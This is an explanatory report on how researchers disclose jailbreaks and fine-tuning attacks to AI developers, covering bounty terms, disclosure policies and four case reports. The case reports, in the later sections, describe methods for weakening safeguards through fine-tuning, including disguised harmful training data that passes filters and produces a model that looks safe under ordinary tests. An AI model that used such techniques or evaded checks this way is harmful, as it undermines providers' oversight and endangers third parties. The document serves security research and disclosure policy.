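# Reporting jailbreaks and fine-tuning flaws to AI developers, and what happens when the fix is partial

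## Background: how security flaws are reported, and why a flaw in a model is hard to fix

Companies that develop AI models use safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop people from using the models for harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. Outside researchers regularly find ways around these safeguards, and many want to warn the company before they tell anyone else. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards had improved but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Most proposals for handling researchers' warnings borrow from software security, which has had a procedure for handling reported flaws for decades.

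### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after an agreed time or once a fix exists. The agreed period of silence, called an embargo, gives the developer time to repair the flaw before publication reveals it to attackers. Publication tells users about the risk, and the prospect of it gives the developer more reason to hurry.

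CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases:

1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher sends a private report to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product, or to a third-party coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the recipient checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
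4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a fix, ideally a software patch, and the reporter confirms that it works.
5. Public awareness: the vendor, the reporter and any coordinator publish advisories.
6. Deployment: the people who run the product install the fix.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the oldest of the coordinators. In November 1988 a self-replicating program called the Internet worm spread across the early network. *Computers at Risk* (National Academies, 1991) recounts that an informal group of users and administrators had to deal with it. The following month DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced the centre (DARPA, 1988). DARPA argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, and wanted a "focal point" for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

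Today CERT/CC checks a report, decides whether to take the case, contacts the vendor and sets a publication date. It then helps to test the patch and warns "downstream" companies, whose own products contain the flawed component. Each flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The reporter remains free to publish at any time, so the embargo before the publication date depends on the reporter's goodwill. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with the open-ended secrecy agreements that AI companies attach to some bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reported flaws under set terms).

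Deadlines differ between organisations. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has that default. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a standard or to a core part of an operating system. Government Technology reported that under the 2000 policy CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits, which are code that demonstrates the attack.

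Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, sets the familiar 90-day deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the release to give users time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details on day 90, unless the vendor asks for an extension and can finish the patch within 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. Since July 2025, the team has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the details (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the 90-day deadlines were still in use in November 2026.

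An embargo works only while nobody else finds the same flaw, and that has become less likely. *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, from The Decoder, describes how the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors in 2026. Third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. The Linux developer Willy Tarreau recalled on a mailing list that he had predicted "the death of embargoes" months earlier, in an exchange that Ruano Rincón (2026) continued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. AI developers are therefore adopting a procedure that is becoming less reliable in software security.

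### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of blocked requests, so it is much more valuable to an attacker than a jailbreak that yields only one answer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell it as a service, which lets customers adapt a model to their own work without having a copy of it. A fine-tuning attack uses that service to weaken the model's safeguards.

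The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as "misuse enablement" and separates them by what the attacker needs. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send the model requests, while a fine-tuning attack requires some control over the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads an openly released model also has that control, but there is then no provider between them and the model who could receive a report and change the service.

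A provider can intervene at several points. It can remove dangerous material from the training data. It can change the model, either by training it to refuse or by "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge the model already has. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which distinguishes these model-level changes from external tools such as classifiers. A classifier, or filter, is a separate automated check that flags or blocks harmful content. Different classifiers can screen users' requests, the model's answers, and the examples customers upload for fine-tuning. The provider can also verify who holds an account, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, close the account, or reserve fine-tuning for approved customers.

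A repair's effect depends on where the developer makes it. Closing an account stops one person, but everyone else can still use the method. A filter on requests does not stop a fine-tuning attack whose training examples go undetected.

### What a fix can remove

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of a detective novel and does not want it to name the murderer. A reader reports that the chatbot gives the name when asked "Who is the murderer?" The publisher adds a filter that blocks those words. This stops the one example that was reported, but asking "Which of them did it?" still works.

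The publisher then trains a classifier on several hundred ways of asking who the murderer is. Direct questions now fail however the reader words them, so one technique is gone, but a reader who asks for a summary of the last chapter still learns the murderer's name. The underlying weakness is that the chatbot has the whole book and will reveal the ending whenever a request does not look like a question about the murderer. To remove that weakness, the publisher would have to withhold the final chapters, and then readers who have finished the book could no longer discuss the ending with the chatbot.

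The first two repairs are partial fixes. A partial fix stops only some uses of a reported method, or stops that method but not neighbouring ones, which are different attacks that reach the same result. Neighbouring methods often exploit the same weakness, as the request for a summary does here. All three repairs look the same to a reporter who only retries the original question, because it fails each time. That check is enough to close many software cases, but it reveals little about a model, and least about how the model would withstand an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds.

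In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the NCSC, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The article is about prompt injection, a related flaw in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, but the point about wording applies equally to jailbreaks. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions can be right if they refer to different things, since a developer might block a technique within days but need years to fix the weakness behind it.

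### Where the comparison with software holds and where it fails

Much of the comparison with software holds. A private report gives an AI developer time to work on a fix before the flaw becomes public, as it does a software company. Deploying the fix may even be easier. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) observes that companies that run their software as an online service can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly, and a company that hosts its own model is in the same position. Partial fixes also occur in software. In 2020 Project Zero began adding incomplete patches to the original report instead of opening a new one, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

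Flaws in models differ from conventional software flaws in their root cause. In SQL injection, an old flaw in websites, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models permit no equivalent, since a model processes both instructions and data as text to continue. A jailbreak poses a somewhat different problem, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the model has to distinguish acceptable ones from harmful ones. The model learned that distinction from examples, so engineers can't fix the flaw by correcting a line of code. They have to retrain the model and measure its behaviour again.

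People in the field disagree about whether such a tendency is a vulnerability. NVIDIA holds that CVE numbers should generally go to the software around a model, not to the model's statistical behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, expects to issue CVE numbers for AI flaws. A company that does not regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities may exclude them from its channel for security reports.

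Learned behaviour is also probabilistic, so the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that a report state how often the unwanted output appears. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the blocked result. Suppose a fix cuts that rate from 20% to 2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker had an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries before the fix, and has an 87% chance in a hundred tries after it. The attack still works but takes about ten times as many attempts, which may deter some people and gives the provider more failed attempts to notice.

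One flaw may also affect several companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) documents two jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, giving them between 17 and 50 days' notice. The note includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC reports that various vendors had changed their services but does not specify which ones or how, so it is unknown whether they removed an example, a technique or something deeper.

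When a shared software component has a flaw, a coordinator can usually identify who must repair it, but this is harder with machine learning. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. It found no obvious party to contact, because the inventors of the method do not run the affected products and the companies that do are difficult to identify. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared infrastructure that would pass each report to everyone affected. It also calls for safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and keep to stated rules. A first version of the infrastructure appeared in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that can send reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

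Lastly, a software patch normally takes nothing away from honest users, whereas a stricter filter on a model blocks more legitimate requests. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A loose filter catches 80 of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 requests. A stricter one catches 95 and wrongly blocks 1%, about 10,000. The stricter filter therefore stops 15 more harmful requests but refuses about 9,000 more legitimate ones, many of them perhaps from biology students or security engineers. Restricting what a system may do, instead of filtering what people ask, also makes it less useful. The Record notes that the author of one proposed remedy for prompt injection conceded it would "massively limit" what AI agents can do. Developers therefore have a reason not to fix a flaw completely, even when they could.

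Reporting programmes do not show how much a fix reduces harm. The NCSC and AISI welcomed such programmes in September 2025 but cautioned that having one does not automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. After a fix, some attackers may give up, while others may switch to a neighbouring method or another company's model, which is called displacement. The harm at stake also depends on uplift, the capability a jailbreak gave attackers beyond what they could already do with other tools. It is much easier for a developer to show that a reported prompt no longer works than to establish whether total misuse has fallen or moved elsewhere.

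## What developers' published policies let outside researchers report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the published reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 64% of the companies have a public channel for security reports, but only three state that they accept reports of jailbreaks.

### How AI companies treat reports about AI flaws

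The researchers drew their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. The sample includes developers of large models, makers of applications that use those models, and suppliers of tools for training them. The researchers checked each company's website, bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and security.txt, a standard file that lists a website's security contact.

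The search found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. The team split what those 48 companies wrote about AI into 422 passages and gave each a theme. To test the method, two researchers coded 100 passages separately and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

In their revised paper of January 2026, Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups:

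- 46 companies (17%) are "proactive": they tell researchers how they treat AI flaws, and most accept at least some kinds.
- 115 companies (44%) are "silent": they have a channel for security reports, but their own policies do not mention AI flaws.
- 103 companies (39%) are "restrictive": 96 of them have no channel for any kind of flaw, and seven have a channel but refuse reports about AI.

Google, Meta and Anthropic are among the nine companies classed as proactive, those with the most developed rules for AI flaws, but all three exclude jailbreaks from their main bounty programmes. At the time of the survey, OpenAI was one of eight companies that accepted reports of AI flaws only through a separate channel, such as an e-mail address, and paid nothing for them.

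Whether a policy covers a flaw depends heavily on the type of flaw. The table shows how often the policies list some common types as in or out of scope. "Model extraction" means copying a model by studying its answers, and a "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
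| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble conventional security failures or threaten their own property, but they are less willing to accept reports of unwanted output. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks, but this is three of the 11 companies that mention them, or about 1% of the whole sample. The survey has no category for fine-tuning attacks. The closest is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.

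Eight companies explain their exclusions by saying they want evidence of a measurable effect on security. Seven say the behaviour is normal for a model, and five say nobody can reproduce the problem reliably. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session, and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason fits jailbreaks badly, because a jailbreak could help a user build a chemical weapon that harms people who don't use the product. It makes sense in ordinary security work, where a flaw counts because it exposes another customer's account or data.

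Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accept reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents visible failures and underrepresents technical attacks that companies fixed quietly.

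A company's policy also does not always match what it does. The coding tool Cursor had a policy that did not mention AI, but its maker has patched at least one serious prompt injection flaw. Ten companies run private programmes whose rules only invited researchers can read. The survey did not include interviews with companies or people who had sent reports, so it cannot show how many reports receive an answer or lead to a fix. At least twenty companies revised their rules on AI in 2024, and the survey does not cover any changes made after its tracking ended in August 2025.

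### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Several of the largest developers have since started new programmes. The table compares the main ones. A dash means a term does not apply because the programme excludes jailbreaks. The entries for Meta and for confidentiality at Anthropic follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. In each programme, the developer decides how severe a finding is.

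| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope | Who may take part | Reward for a jailbreak | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | Universal, biology only | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by a confidentiality agreement | Unclear |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Universal, these fields only | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 (May 2025) | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
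| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Meta bug bounty | No | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI bug bounty | No | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI offers the largest reward, but sets narrow conditions for earning it. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent one for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the payment from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which set the earlier terms, required a single prompt that obtained answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. The confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and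 message.

The company's public programme covers a broader subject but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI launched it in March for problems such as hijacking another user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. Researchers can also report ways to evade account bans. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

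At Google, a researcher can report a jailbreak only through the feedback tools inside the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the company's AI reward programme, which pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools, which were a "thumbs-down" button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and neither guaranteed a response.

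SpaceXAI's security file, published under the company's former name, xAI, lists a safety email address for reporting jailbreaks and directs reports of product flaws to the paid bounty program.

Anthropic similarly excludes jailbreaks from its main security bounty and asks people to e-mail them to a separate address. It promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to act "promptly", but sets no deadline for a fix. It does follow published timelines when it reports flaws in other organisations' software, with a shorter one for flaws that attackers are already using.

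There is little evidence of how well the mailbox works. In an online post, *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a reporter says they received no reply from it in 94 days. Nobody appears to have verified that account, and the same person did get replies from other Anthropic addresses.

Researchers can also sell a finding to a third party. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which covers models from many developers, lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its learned parameters.

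### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic runs both kinds of programme, so its terms show what a researcher gains and gives up under each. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the closed one. Invited researchers received early access to a new version of the company's classifiers, which block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to defeat them. Anthropic said it limited the number of participants so that it could give timely feedback. Later in May 2025 it moved them to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

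The open programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced it when it returned the model to service, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can report it to other affected developers immediately and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The open programme doesn't pay for findings. Anthropic's other programme does, but it doesn't give researchers the same freedom to publish.

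Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The timing fits, but there are other possible reasons. The closed programme began as a test of unreleased defences, which a company would want to keep private. A leaked method for making a biological weapon could also do more lasting harm than most cyber techniques. These reasons justify some secrecy before a fix, and perhaps afterwards if the fix is partial, but they don't explain why the secrecy has no end date.

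Anyone can also use a form linked from Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* to submit a universal jailbreak that yields information about biological threats. This contradicts Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to send such a finding, at least for Anthropic and biology. Anthropic doesn't mention payment or a reply on that page. Researchers would have to send a chemical or nuclear jailbreak to the general mailbox.

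### The case against current practice

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave published their criticism in August 2026 and base much of it on experience. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Their main complaints are that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that existing programmes impose too much secrecy, and that developers grade findings by rules outsiders cannot see.

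Their clearest example of the first problem concerns SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. This is a single report, described by the person who sent it, and the company may have acted on it without replying. Even so, Barton-Cooper could not tell whether anyone had read the message, and so had no basis for deciding whether to warn someone else.

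Better connections do not fully solve the problem. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most of the large developers, and he and Barton-Cooper write that these companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetable for changes and do not guarantee that they will act. Researchers without such contacts may not reach the right team.

The complaint about secrecy concerns its length and scope. Unlike a software embargo, the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic have no end date. A researcher under a software embargo could also tell other affected companies in private, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements allow that. The uncertainty matters most for universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Anthropic takes the opposite approach in its general security policies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it asks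 researchers to send separate reports to every affected organisation and promises never to restrict them, but the policy does not cover adversarial testing of models.

Some researchers may decide not to apply as a result. When OpenAI announced its bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement, and one with relevant interests wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". The comments don't show how many capable people declined to apply, or whether the larger reward has since changed their minds.

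The article describes a conflict of interest in how developers grade reports. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. It also suggests that developers may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Both incentives are plausible, but the article gives no case in which a developer demonstrably downgraded or ignored a report for either reason.

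### The developers' reasons

The main argument for confidentiality is that early publication helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also warn that too much secrecy may frustrate researchers into publishing everything at once or selling the method. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could drive people to the black market.

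Google objects to using bounties for this kind of problem. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature. Google would rather keep the feature and limit how far people can exploit it at scale. Piao and colleagues quote a similar argument from OpenAI, that model security issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". They add their own comparison, that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages.

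A bounty works best when a company can say exactly what it will pay for, recognise duplicates and confirm that the problem has been fixed. Many jailbreaks don't meet these conditions, and a company that paid for every rewording of a known trick could spend a great deal for little benefit. But OpenAI's biological bounty shows that a developer can define a prize narrowly enough to be workable. A company can also reasonably decline to pay for jailbreak reports and still provide an address where researchers can describe a method and get a reply.

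### Proposed remedies and their progress

Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbour, shared reporting infrastructure, a standard report form with agreed rules for testing, and disclosure programmes that cover far more than conventional security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave build on similar ideas but focus on dangerous jailbreaks. They ask developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and share data with each other.

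Developers have partly met a few of these requests. OpenAI's biological programme now runs continuously, although it remains closed and confidential. Anthropic has published draft grading rules for cyber jailbreaks, but not for biological or chemical ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade, with published figures on how often the developer overrules that expert. No programme in the table has announced such a process.

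#### Standard report forms

A common form would save researchers from rewriting the same finding for each company and help developers reproduce the finding. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have taken a small step towards one by adding categories from a well-known list of ten security risks in language models, so a researcher can label a report as an AI flaw. Piao and colleagues found 49 companies that use such platforms but don't mention AI in their own policies, so a researcher can submit an AI flaw to them but cannot know in advance whether it is in scope. The large developers still have separate forms, mailboxes and requirements.

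#### Safe harbour

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause, which offers researchers legal protection, in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Such a clause may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks, since that work usually involves requests that the developer's terms of use prohibit.

In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but Anthropic decides what counts as good faith. The policy invites people to e-mail jailbreaks but also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who reports one may not be protected. The promise also does not rule out closing the researcher's account, which Longpre and colleagues wanted a safe harbour to prevent.

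The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for some testers. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

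This promise is much stronger than an open-ended confidentiality agreement, but it may not help most people who find jailbreaks. It is part of a measure that gives selected evaluators access to developers' models, so researchers who weren't selected may be unable to rely on it. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could also fall under the exception for longer delays. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

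#### FLARE-AI and a central clearinghouse

FLARE-AI, which routes reports to CERT/CC, is the most concrete attempt at shared infrastructure. Built by researchers from six universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, it lets reporters go through an established intermediary instead of finding a contact at each developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC can publish an advisory but cannot make a company repair its model, and an advisory puts less pressure on the company when the full details are too dangerous to release.

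The two authors would go beyond routing and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each finding against a rubric shared by all the large developers, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a payment funded jointly by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish aggregate figures, such as how many serious jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

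Those totals would make it possible to compare how quickly developers respond, which no existing public record allows. But an organisation holding working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for thieves, and someone would have to decide which governments receive the reports. As of August 2026 the clearinghouse was still a proposal, with no host or committed funding.

#### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

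Developers can already warn each other without involving the researcher. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for a process for developers to share information about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

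If a confidentiality agreement stops a researcher from warning a second company, the first company could in principle pass the warning on under the members' information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the sharing agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer cannot tell whether the others have heard about it.

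## Case reports: fine-tuning flaws disclosed to providers

Researchers have been publishing reports of flaws in fine-tuning services since 2023, and four cases have a fairly detailed public record. Three concern OpenAI's service and the fourth concerns Google's. One of the OpenAI cases also covers a Claude model on Amazon's cloud.

### How a fine-tuning service works and where a provider can check

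A customer starts by collecting examples that each pair a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads them in a file, picks a model and starts the training job. OpenAI runs the training and the finished model on its own machines, so it can see the data, the settings, the new model and every request people later send to the model.

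A provider can run classifiers on the uploaded examples, the requests and the answers, and choose which customers may fine-tune. It can also limit the training settings, test the finished model with harmful questions, and withhold the model if it answers too many.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) says that a provider can mix its own refusal examples into the customer's data so that the model keeps its safety training.

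### Getting past the check on data

The earliest case dates from soon after OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-4. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) obtained all their results with OpenAI's data filter running. The filter rejected openly harmful sets of 10 and 100 examples. It also rejected a set of 340 harmful examples that another team had used to remove GPT-4's safeguards, so OpenAI had already closed one published attack.

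The remaining flaw was that training on apparently harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers sent each model 520 harmful requests and had an unmodified GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 0.8% of GPT-4's answers got the most harmful grade. After training on 100 harmless examples, 71.2% did, and the most damaging combination of harmless data raised the figure to 80.8%. One set of 1,000 harmless examples had almost no effect when used alone (1.3%). A filter that looks for harmful content has no obvious way to tell these sets apart, and an honest customer could upload a damaging one by accident.

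Testing the finished model would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. The 80.8% figure comes from requests worded to encourage an answer, which the original GPT-4 consistently resisted. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model plainly, only 3.5% of its answers got the worst grade. Pelrine and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fine-tuning was still vulnerable to all of their attacks when they wrote the paper.

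Halawi's team, whose members worked at Berkeley and MIT, had a closer relationship with OpenAI. They got early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through OpenAI's external testing programme and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing, in line with the usual deadline for disclosing software flaws. The flaw they found lets an attacker disguise harmful training data so that no single example looks harmful.

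The researchers first submitted the harmful data undisguised. OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of it and the company rejected the job. The disguised version passed, and the resulting model complied with 99.4% of disguised harmful requests. It refused all 520 of the same requests in plain English, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong with it. When the researchers used GPT-4 to screen the disguised answers, it flagged only 4.2% of them as harmful. A rule against strange-looking text would have stopped only one of the team's two disguises, because the other looked like ordinary English.

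By the time Halawi and colleagues published, OpenAI was restricting GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners, so the public could not use the attack. It is unclear whether their report led to the restriction. The restriction reduced the number of people who could try the attack but did not make the checks any better at detecting it. The protection also depended on which models OpenAI restricted. The team found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, could not learn the disguise, and expected more capable models to be more vulnerable.

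By January 2025, outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (*No, of course I can!*, 2025) fine-tuned it to test a method that uses only harmless-looking training examples to exploit the way models refuse. They compared these examples with several other kinds of training data, using 300 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training data | Attack success rate on GPT-4o |
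|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.6% |
| Openly harmful examples | Blocked by OpenAI |
| Ordinary harmless examples | 4.3% |
| First earlier method with harmless examples | 1.3% |
| Second earlier method with harmless examples | 6% |
| New method | 57% |

The two earlier methods did worse than no training at all. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was moderating fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones. Their tests on Llama 3 8B, an open model with no provider checking it, support this. The same two methods reached 73% and 56% there, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers used about five times as many examples. The results are consistent with OpenAI's defences stopping the known methods but missing a similar one.

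The researchers reproduced this pattern with a defence of their own. The earlier methods mostly changed how a model began its answers, so the team had the original model write the opening words and the fine-tuned model continue. On Llama, this cut the two earlier methods from 73% and 56% to 14% and 10%, but the new method only from 56% to 48%.

Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud, raising the success rate there from 1.3% to 72%. They had told OpenAI about the flaw on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on 21 February, five weeks after first contact. Piao and colleagues, however, classed OpenAI among the companies that paid nothing for AI flaws.

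OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and gave permission to publish. The statements they endorsed do not mention a fix, so readers cannot tell from them whether the method still worked when the paper came out.

### Limiting the training settings

In the fourth case, the attacker has no use for the fine-tuned model. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that the progress figures a fine-tuning service returns during training can help an attacker find more effective prompt injections against the original model. Unlike the other three methods, this one doesn't weaken the model's safeguards. Filtering the training data is also less useful against it, because the data need not teach the model anything harmful.

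The researchers tested prompt injections on two of Google's Gemini models. Using the training figures raised the success rate from 28% to 65% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 43% to 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each attack cost less than $10.

The researchers told Google on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. That took about four and a half months, well beyond the 90 days that Google's own Project Zero allows other software companies. Google raised the minimums for two settings on the Gemini API, the interface the researchers had used. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. Its minimum rose from 10⁻⁴⁵, which in effect allowed training that changed nothing, to 10⁻³. The batch size is the number of examples the service processes together. Its minimum rose from one to four, so a customer could no longer match a reported figure to a single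 example.

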